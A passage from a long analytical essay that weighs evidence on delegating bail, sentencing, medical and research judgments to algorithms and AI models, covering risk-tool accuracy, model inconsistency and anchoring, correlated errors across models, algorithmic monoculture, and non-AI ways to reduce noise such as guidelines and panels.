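These results support delegating fewer decisions than the earlier simulation did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that outcomes improved when an algorithm replaced the judges only in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them in every case, whether outcomes improved depended on how one weighed jailing people against the risk of releasing them. A court could therefore have good reason to automate some bail decisions but no clear reason to automate the rest.

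Angelova and colleagues found more extensive failings in another city, where nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became much more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, even though that arrest was irrelevant to the cases before them. The best 10 percent of judges could tell which cases were real exceptions to the algorithm's advice, or what Meehl called broken legs.

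### The accuracy of risk tools in use

The New York model was built for research, and most tools that courts use are simpler and older. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for assessing criminal risk, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The widely used Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. The proportion of correct predictions can be misleading. If only 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right 95 percent of the time but identifies none of the people who do.

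In a systematic review of six pretrial tools, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing tools, the range was 0.57 to 0.75 among studies with more than 500 people. If scores follow a normal distribution in each group, the average scores of reoffenders and others differ by half a standard deviation at an AUC of 0.64 and by nearly nine-tenths at 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily in either case.

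More sophisticated methods do not always help, because the recorded facts about a defendant are few and simple. *Psychological AI* describes a simpler method that selects a few facts, estimates their weights and then rounds the weights, giving up precision to predict better. The COMPAS tool, by contrast, uses more than 130 variables.

A modest AUC does not show that judges do better, and laboratory comparisons of people and algorithms have had mixed results. In the most famous, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online, most with no experience of criminal justice, and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted who would reoffend within two years and were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

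This near tie shows that people can use a short list of good predictors about as well as COMPAS, but it doesn't show how well they judge in court. Critics of risk tools often cite it as proof that COMPAS is no better than amateurs, and *Psychological AI* makes the same claim. But the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which no judge does, and people were considerably less accurate in later experiments without this feedback. The descriptions also contained only a few relevant facts. A judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and the behavior of everyone in the room, which creates much more opportunity for noise.

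One field study found that a deployed tool did worse than judges. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool. To release a defendant, judges could require a signature, a small cash payment or a large one. The tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges working alone did, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. Seeing the tool's score made no significant difference to judges' error rates.

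This need not contradict Angelova and colleagues, who compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on how much risk its designers decided justifies cash bail. A tool can rank defendants roughly correctly and still have the wrong threshold. Premise 3 concerns the whole decision, so an institution has to test both the ranking and the threshold.

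### Current AI models against professionals

The models behind chatbots can read a patient's notes or a legal brief, so they can make judgments that no one could have written a scoring formula for. They have done well against doctors on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers adapted difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* so that a doctor or an AI system had to ask questions and order tests step by step. The AI system diagnosed 80 percent of the cases correctly, while 21 practicing physicians averaged 20 percent.

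That gap exaggerates the difference in ordinary practice. The physicians were generalists working without colleagues or reference sources, and the journal had published the cases because they were unusual. A study led by Peter Brodeur and Thomas Buckley instead used fewer than 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department. From the information available at triage, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of the patients. Two attending physicians working from the same written records did so for roughly half. This comparison is fairer, though neither the model nor the physicians could examine the patients.

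Doctors have done better with images. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists scored 83 percent on a test of 50 difficult scans, and GPT-5 scored 30 percent. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro got about half of the scans right. The best models are now well ahead of both of these models, so the radiologists may no longer lead on that test.

In law, the results depend on what counts as the right answer. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared lawyers with four AI products on about 200 legal research questions. The products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law governed a car accident. It chose the legally correct answer every time, whereas federal judges in an earlier experiment had done so about half the time. Many of these questions have answers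 that lawyers can look up, and for those the case for premise 3 is strong. But in their war-crimes experiment, Posner and Saran took no position on whether a judge who bends a rule to avoid a harsh result has made an error.

Forecasting is the cleanest test because the answers to questions about future events can't be in a model's training data, they become known whatever the forecast was, and neither the people nor the models being compared decide them. Researchers score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, and lower scores are better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and 0.101 for the best AI model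 it had ranked. It estimated from the trend that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Few courts or hospitals have anyone as accurate as a superforecaster, so a model could be less accurate than superforecasters and still more accurate than the people it would replace.

A model that answers separate questions well may still fail at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Deciding a case likewise takes more than answering a well-posed question, because someone first has to work out which facts are missing and which questions matter.

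### Judging research, with and without an answer key

Scientific research involves both kinds of judgment, so it shows how much the results depend on having an answer to check against. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of them, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the physicists then found that the errors were in their own solutions.

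Models also do well at designing experiments when a score shows whether the experiments worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems with a fixed computing-time budget. The models only chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate program wrote the code. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, the best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing to reach the same result (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The ratio is uncertain because there were only eight problems, but even the low end of the interval favors the model.

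Nobody can score a research proposal this way before someone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent on a test of this length, so the model was at best slightly better than chance. The other models did no better than guessing. The paper estimated that an experienced researcher would score 77 percent.

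Some of the models' mistakes resemble the human errors that people attribute to noise. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, although order has nothing to do with merit. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when instructed not to.

Baig and colleagues found that extra reasoning reliably helped only Fable 5, whose score rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort. Newer models were not necessarily better, as Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and scored no better than chance.

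It is harder to say whether the models or the researchers had better judgment. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, human judgment has to serve as the truth for tasks like this, and people often disagree. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another on 53 percent of comparisons, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments that a researcher had revised after talking to a colleague and felt strongly about. It reached 77 percent only when Baig and colleagues also restricted the test to proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

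The researchers' advantage is therefore limited to cases that one of them found clear. Even that figure may slightly overstate their performance, because Baig and colleagues used agreement in the same data to check that their filters worked, though they think their method of combining scores from different researchers has the opposite effect. One reader discussing *TASTE* online calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models could not search the web. Only the researchers could talk through their disagreements. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time and help.

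Other attempts to find a standard for research judgment have their own weaknesses:

- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. A brilliant idea that no human pursued that year would also have scored badly.
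- *TastyBench* asked models which papers would gather citations fastest. They were poor at it, but the team behind the test suspects that citations are a flawed measure of a good project.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

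All three support the same conclusion as *TASTE*, and the last finds the divide within a single task. People widely agree on what makes a study well designed, but the value of a question is much more a matter of opinion.

### Which decisions allow a test

The physics problems had solutions that anyone could check, so the physicists could discover that their own answers were wrong. *TASTE* would have given a model a lower score for judging better than the researchers. The same difficulty in recognizing better judgment applies, to varying degrees, to the decisions that advocates want to hand to AI.

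An insurer eventually learns what each claim cost, and a hospital often learns from later tests whether a diagnosis was right. Institutions that get this kind of feedback can compare their experts with a model on their own past cases, then repeat the comparison on new ones. The evidence from Meehl onward gives them good reason to expect the model to be more accurate than the experts, or at least equally accurate and less expensive.

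Bail and parole decisions can only partly be tested this way, because nobody sees what jailed people would have done if released. Random assignment makes up for much of this missing information, and in the New York study a well-built model outperformed judges, though only in simulation. Not every tool a court might buy would have this advantage, so a court would need to test its own tool, at its own threshold, before relying on the result.

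No later event shows whether seven years was the right sentence for a robbery. Reoffending can be measured, but it bears on only one of the purposes of punishment. A model trained to reproduce what judges usually do would remove their inconsistency, as Goldberg's formulas did for his clinicians. But the larger gain in accuracy in his study came from fitting the weights to patients' known diagnoses, and there is no equivalent record of which sentences were just.

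## How consistent AI models are, and what happens when they err alike

A fixed formula like the Public Safety Assessment gives inconsistent results only when its inputs are inconsistent, for example when one clerk counts an old warrant and another leaves it out. A language model builds an answer one piece of text at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next piece and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely piece. At ordinary settings, the model can therefore give different answers to the same question. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely piece, so a user might expect it to be as repeatable as a formula.

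### One question asked twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested that expectation on hard cases. They took 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented and used a model to condense each into five paragraphs that changed the names and gave the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three leading 2024 models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words and at temperature 0.

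Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received, although it runs only at temperature 1.

The companies do not publish how their systems work, so the cause is uncertain, but rounding is a likely one. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. If every step is rounded to a whole number, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Servers may add in a different order from one request to the next. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only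 differences in the weight given to the same arguments.

The models are less inconsistent than these percentages suggest, because a question counted as unstable if just one answer out of 20 differed. Even if every unstable question had split ten to ten, two answers to the same question would have conflicted only about 23 percent of the time for GPT-4o and about 6 percent for Claude 3.5. The test also provides little evidence about easy cases, where the models are presumably steadier.

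An institution can cheaply remove most of this noise by asking the model the same question many times and taking the majority answer, whereas no court could have a judge decide the same case afresh that many times. If 70 percent of a model's answers favor one party, a single answer has a 30 percent chance of favoring the other, but the majority of 21 answers has less than a 3 percent chance of doing so.

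The vote makes the result repeatable but doesn't make a close case any clearer. Virginia's Supreme Court once removed a judge for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. A model near a tie does something similar, but nobody sees that chance was involved. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Eric Posner said that in close calls he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

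### Order, stray numbers and wording

Asking repeatedly does not help when an irrelevant detail pushes every answer the same way. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, for such an influence. The study used six simplified Polish criminal cases that judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and lay people had rated in an earlier experiment. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, presented in either order. Each model gave 720 ratings of the probability of guilt, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

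| Who rated the cases | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Order influenced GPT-4o about as much as it did people, and GPT-5.2 about a third as much. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, order accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and less than 1 percent in GPT-5.2's. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 barely changed the pattern, so this was a systematic error that a majority vote would preserve.

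GPT-4o also had a weakness that the human participants lacked. When it gave an interim rating halfway through the file, its final rating rose by 0.7 or 1.3 points, depending on the order of the evidence. In people, an interim rating instead strengthened the influence of whichever part came last. A court that tested a model only for known human failings would have missed this effect.

Findings on anchoring in language models conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which some models were less susceptible. In one, which tested 11 models, these were the larger models and those that reason before answering. In the other, which tested price negotiations, they were again the reasoning models. But Lou and Sun (2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they told the models to ignore the anchor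 or to think step by step.

How much an anchor sways a model may depend more on the model's confidence than on its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that a confident model resists an anchor even when its answer is wrong, while a hesitant one follows the anchor even when its answer is accurate. If models are hesitant about sentencing, a prosecutor's demand could strongly influence them.

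The style of a text can also change a model's decisions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) asked models to choose one of two options or neither, and varied only the style of the text they read. Adding informal filler words reversed about 12 percent of a Llama model's decisions and about 2 percent of a GPT model's. Small words typical of regional varieties of English had nearly the same effect, so in a court such errors might affect some groups more than others. Newer or larger models tended to be more consistent, which fits the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

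Models also differ from one another, as judges do. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave several models identical stories about a party that might profitably break a contract. One model recommended breaking it 3.9 percent of the time and another 100 percent of the time. Telling models to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to recommend breaking the contract and others less likely. A court system that used one model everywhere would end such disagreement, but its rulings would depend on which model it had bought and might change with an upgrade. When the exonerating evidence came last, GPT-5.2 rated the same defendants 0.9 points guiltier than GPT-4o had. That difference was larger than the effect of evidence order on GPT-5.2's own ratings.

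### A judge unmoved by sympathy

The best-known evidence that models resist irrelevant influences is the simulated war-crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o, unlike the federal judges, followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant. Holger Spamann, who re-analyzed the asylum and clock-change studies, designed the original experiment with Lars Klöhn. They used a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

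In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts in its responses but treated them as legally irrelevant.

Anyone who thinks a likable defendant should get the same ruling as an unlikable one will probably see this consistency as a virtue. Posner and Saran doubt that it is, partly because the model ruled much as law students had. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they argue that GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals unless law students are better judges than professionals.

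The comparison with students is a weak argument because it rests on the assumption that experience taught the judges when to depart from the rules. Experience did not make sentencing judges or underwriters less noisy, or help clinicians beat formulas. The experiment is also small, with only about eight judges for each of the four versions of the case. Some judges would also reject the praise. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court, wrote that if the law and evidence compel a result she dislikes, "I will hold my nose and do it," though she might urge the appeals court to reconsider its approach.

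A better argument for the judges is that rules sometimes produce bad results that their drafters did not foresee. When judges have varied philosophies, some will object, and their opinions give higher courts a reason to revisit the rule. A model that always follows the rules will apply a bad rule to everyone it covers. Posner and Saran doubt that strict rule-following is desirable in many cases. That seems too pessimistic about routine matters, such as which state's law governs a car accident, where people on both sides benefit from knowing the answer in advance.

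Nor does resisting sympathy make GPT-4o immune to irrelevant influences, since the order of the evidence did sway it.

### How shared errors add up

When many judges make unrelated mistakes, their errors partly cancel in the total because some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, but an error repeated in every decision does not cancel.

Suppose that each of *n* decisions has an error with a standard deviation of σ, and that the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs:

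variance of total error = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If 10,000 sentences each have a typical error of 12 months and the errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total error is 12 × √10,000, or 1,200 months, which is 0.12 months per sentence. If ρ is 0.01 instead, the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. The standard deviation is therefore about ten times as large, at about 12,000 months, or 1.2 months per sentence. Nobody comparing a few pairs of cases would notice a correlation of 0.01. Adding more cases would barely reduce the error per sentence, because the standard deviation of the average error cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 1.2 months here.

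Human errors are correlated, because a harsh judge is harsh in case after case. In the sentencing experiment by Clancy and colleagues, disagreement between judges accounted for 55% of the variation in sentences, and differences in average severity made up 21 of those percentage points. This suggests a correlation of about 0.38 between two errors by the same judge. If 40 such judges share 10,000 cases equally, two cases have the same judge about one time in 40, so the average correlation is 0.38/40, or roughly 0.01. An ordinary court can therefore already have the correlation in the example.

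If one of those judges decided all 10,000 cases, the correlation would be 0.38 and the spread of the total would be about six times as large as with 40 judges. The same would apply to a court that delegated every case to one model. To keep the total as predictable as it was with 40 judges, the model's overall leaning would have to be about a sixth as large as a typical judge's. That may be achievable, and the comparison favors the judges because it leaves out errors they all share, such as New York judges giving too much weight to the current charge.

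Once a court has chosen its model, the shared part of the error is the bias term in the formula for mean squared error. Before that choice, nobody knows the size or direction of the shared error, so it is useful to treat it as a correlation among errors.

Independent errors also cancel out only in the total, which does not help the people they affect. A defendant who gets three years too many gains nothing when another gets three years too few, and correlation between errors does not change the average squared error of individual decisions. Correlation matters when the decisions have a combined effect. An insurer can survive thousands of unrelated pricing mistakes but may go bankrupt if it underprices every policy of a certain kind. In a court, a shared error can fill the prisons or affect a whole group of defendants.

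### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several models from different companies is a useful precaution only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among those options at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

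Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A court that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would also tend to choose those, and the study did not measure how much. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will appear to share an error when they are all correct. The same problem affects another test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, but any mistake by the human rater would show up as a shared error in every model.

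The legal questions provide similar evidence. The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's main test agreed with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time, but with the actual court only 46 to 54 percent of the time. Similar training may explain this, or the five-paragraph summaries may have favored one side in some cases. The contract study shows that models can also disagree completely. Its models had to make a recommendation that depends on how much weight a promise deserves, and models from different companies may differ more on that than on a question with a known answer.

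### Many institutions, one algorithm

The danger grows when separate institutions adopt the same system, which critics call "algorithmic monoculture." They usually compare it to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

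In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. A small invented example shows how the harm arises:

- *The candidates.* One of three candidates is outstanding. A recruiter ranks her first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and third 25 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent.
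- *Both firms use the algorithm.* One of them hires her whenever she is in the top two, which is 80 percent of the time.
- *Both firms use recruiters.* The firm that chooses first hires her 50 percent of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's recruiter gives her a fresh look and prefers her to the remaining candidate 62.5 percent of the time. Together they hire her 81.25 percent of the time.

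Each firm still does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. Switching raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 40.6 to 47.5 percent if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 37.5 to 40 percent if its rival uses the algorithm. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with a 40 percent chance instead of the 40.6 percent it would have had if both had used recruiters.

The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 65 percent of the time, and otherwise ranked them second or third equally often, sharing it would beat using two recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove only that the harm occurs at some levels of accuracy, under conditions that many ranking models meet. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total loss in a related hiring market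 and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

For individual applicants, the effect can be much larger. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion is an error. But if the shared model wrongly ranked an applicant below the top quarter, all 20 firms would reject that applicant.

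Courts do not compete for defendants, so the hiring results apply to them only indirectly. The closest parallel is an appeal, where a second judge may notice what the first one missed. If the same model decided both the case and the appeal, it would mostly repeat its mistakes.

### Is a shared error easier to find and fix?

Defenders of delegation can reply that a shared error is easier to find and that one correction fixes it everywhere. The first claim is often true, because a model can be rerun with one detail changed. Bessis and colleagues only had to swap two parts of a file and run it several hundred times to find out whether order affected GPT-5.2. Researchers have argued about the Israeli parole boards since 2011 and still do not know why approvals fell, because nobody can rerun a hearing with the prisoner in a different place in the queue.

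But this kind of test finds only the influences that someone thinks to vary, and it works best when the detail clearly should not matter. It cannot show that a model's prison sentences for robbery are too long. When two human judges treat the same offense very differently, a lawyer who sees both cases knows that something may be wrong. Using a single model removes that warning, and a noise audit of the model would find almost nothing.

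Using one model to check another helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models overestimated their accuracy, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to four-option questions, and the checker is also wrong on 50 of those questions. At the 60 percent rate of agreement when both are wrong, the checker approves 30 of the mistakes, compared with about 17 if it chose among the wrong options at random. When the only choices are release and detention, there is only one wrong answer, so the checker approves all 50.

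Users have had little success correcting the errors they find. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the influence of evidence order by about a fifth, and telling it to act as a legal expert or be ready to justify its answer made no reliable difference. Across both models, Bessis and colleagues found the effect of such instructions limited and inconsistent. Switching to GPT-5.2 reduced the influence of order by almost three-quarters. A court that relies on a commercial model may therefore have to wait for its supplier to fix an error. It would then have to test the new version from the beginning and consider whether to reopen every case the old one had decided.

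## Other ways to reduce noise, and AI as adviser

Chatziathanasiou warns of "problem gerrymandering" in the debate about hungry judges, by which he means selecting the facts that define a problem so that a favored solution fits it. He asks readers to imagine that Israeli legislators had responded to the parole study by handing the decisions to an algorithm. He thinks this would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem, since hunger probably did not cause the pattern in the study.

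The charge is reasonable even if the parole study is right. If hunger makes judges refuse parole, the obvious remedy is to schedule meals, and a writer who goes straight from hungry judges to algorithms has skipped it. But scheduled meals won't settle disagreements between judges about how serious bank robbery is. Most of the measured noise comes from disagreements of this kind, so premise 4 depends on how AI compares with other ways to reduce them.

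### Breaks and random order

In the newer Israeli data, a prisoner's chance of parole fell by about 1.4 percentage points with each later position in a session, so the last prisoner in a session of ten cases would be about 13 points worse off than the first. If fatigue caused the whole decline and a break reversed it, a break after every fifth case would reduce the largest gap to less than 6 points and the squared noise due to position by about three-quarters. Elsewhere breaks seem to matter less. Lunch made no visible difference to release rates in the large American city, and the Swedish nurses rated calls much the same before and after a rest.

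Random case order would stop lawyers from presenting their strongest clients first and prevent prisoners without lawyers from always going last, but it would not make judges less tired. It would also let a court check for fatigue if breaks came after a fixed number of cases. Otherwise, judges could still put off long cases until after lunch, which produced a decline in Glöckner's simulation even though the cases arrived in random order.

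### Averaging independent judgments

If *n* people judge a case independently and an institution averages their answers, the noise variance falls to 1/*n* of its original size and the bias stays:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

The person in the earlier example had a bias of 2 and noise of 4, which gave a mean squared error of 20. Averaging the judgments of a panel of three such people would reduce the error to 4 + 16/3, or about 9.3. A noise-free machine with a bias of 3 has an error of 9, so it would be slightly more accurate than the panel of three but less accurate than a panel of four. In the sentencing experiment where two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, the averages of two three-judge panels would typically differ by about 2 years.

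There is some evidence from medicine that pooling judgments works in practice. In a 2019 study led by the physician Michael Barnett, individual doctors and medical students listed the correct diagnosis in 62.5 percent of online cases, while the pooled answers of nine of them included it in 85.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the panel members' errors are unrelated. If members talk before they write down their answers, the first speaker may influence the rest, and averaging cannot remove an error they share. Panels also take more time. A parole board that spends six minutes on a case could ask for two more opinions, but a court cannot hold every trial three times. The court could reserve panels for long sentences, or have colleagues read the file when the first judge found a case close.

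### Scoring each aspect separately

As part of decision hygiene, Kahneman and his co-authors recommend scoring each aspect of a case before forming an overall view. This is meant to stop a strong first impression from influencing later judgments.

The best evidence for separate scoring comes from hiring. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews also put the same questions to every candidate, so separate scoring may explain only part of the difference. Much less evidence comes from courts. A sentencing judge could easily score harm, culpability and criminal record separately, but two judges who weigh those aspects differently would still give different sentences.

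### Sentencing guidelines

Guidelines address that disagreement by fixing how much each factor counts. The US federal guidelines of 1987 gave judges a narrow sentencing range for each combination of offense and criminal record. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges who were randomly assigned cases. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In the first years afterward, they differed by 11 percent, or 3.9 months.

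In January 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang, who also worked on the study of bail overrides, examined the sentences of almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges doubled after the ruling. While the guidelines were binding, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences about 2.8 months longer than an average judge. If the spread of judges' averages doubles, squared level noise quadruples.

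This is good evidence that a written rule can reduce noise without a machine. It also supports the case for delegation, because the reduction depended heavily on judges having to obey the rule. But these figures may overstate how consistent the whole system was under binding guidelines. Prosecutors choose the charge, which largely determined the sentencing range, so some of the judges' discretion passed to prosecutors. Comparisons between judges do not capture that discretion.

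Greater consistency also did not settle how severe sentences should be. The US Sentencing Commission calculated that federal offenders sentenced in 2002 would spend about twice as long in prison as those sentenced in 1984. Congress had also abolished parole and passed mandatory minimum sentences, so the guidelines were only one cause. Anyone who thinks the new sentences were too long will conclude that the system reduced noise but increased bias. The main danger of a consistent machine is that it would do the same.

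### A randomized trial of a bail score

An institution can also keep its human decision-makers and give them a machine's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial of this in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either released the defendant on a signature bond (a promise to return) or required cash bail. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every defendant, but they gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the defendant's criminal history only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and defense lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

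Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that one judge held all these hearings. The analysis therefore cannot show whether a score makes different judges' decisions more alike, the question that matters most for noise.

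In Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout and 70 percent without it, so the advice raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points. The judge required cash bail from about a quarter of defendants either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time, but in the preprint's counts that is the rate of agreement without the printout.

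The judge could err by releasing someone on a signature bond who was then arrested again, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but the trial assigned the printouts essentially at random, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released 1 percentage point more of these people in one group, the judge must have required cash bail from 1 point fewer.

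The trial's preliminary counts show how this works:

| Share of all defendants | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and arrested again | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released and not arrested again | 52.4% | 53.1% |

Mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points and successful releases rose by 0.7 points, which means unnecessary cash bail also fell by 0.7 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, also found no significant change in either kind of error. The combined change has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction, based on a rough calculation from the counts. The trial therefore makes a large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

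The score alone would have been harsher than the judge. Among defendants whose score the judge did not see, it recommended cash bail for 36 percent, while the judge required it from 25 percent. This is why Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. They found no clear reduction in releases followed by a new arrest. Their data favor the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release, and favor neither at lower ratios.

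They also gave the facts used in the score to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. Current models are far more capable, and Llama 3 was not given the police officer's account, so the result is weak evidence of what a court could achieve with AI today.

James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm apparently "had been set to be too harsh." The team argued that recalibration could fix this. They may be right, but a lower threshold for release would not make the score better at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones.

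### What the later results add

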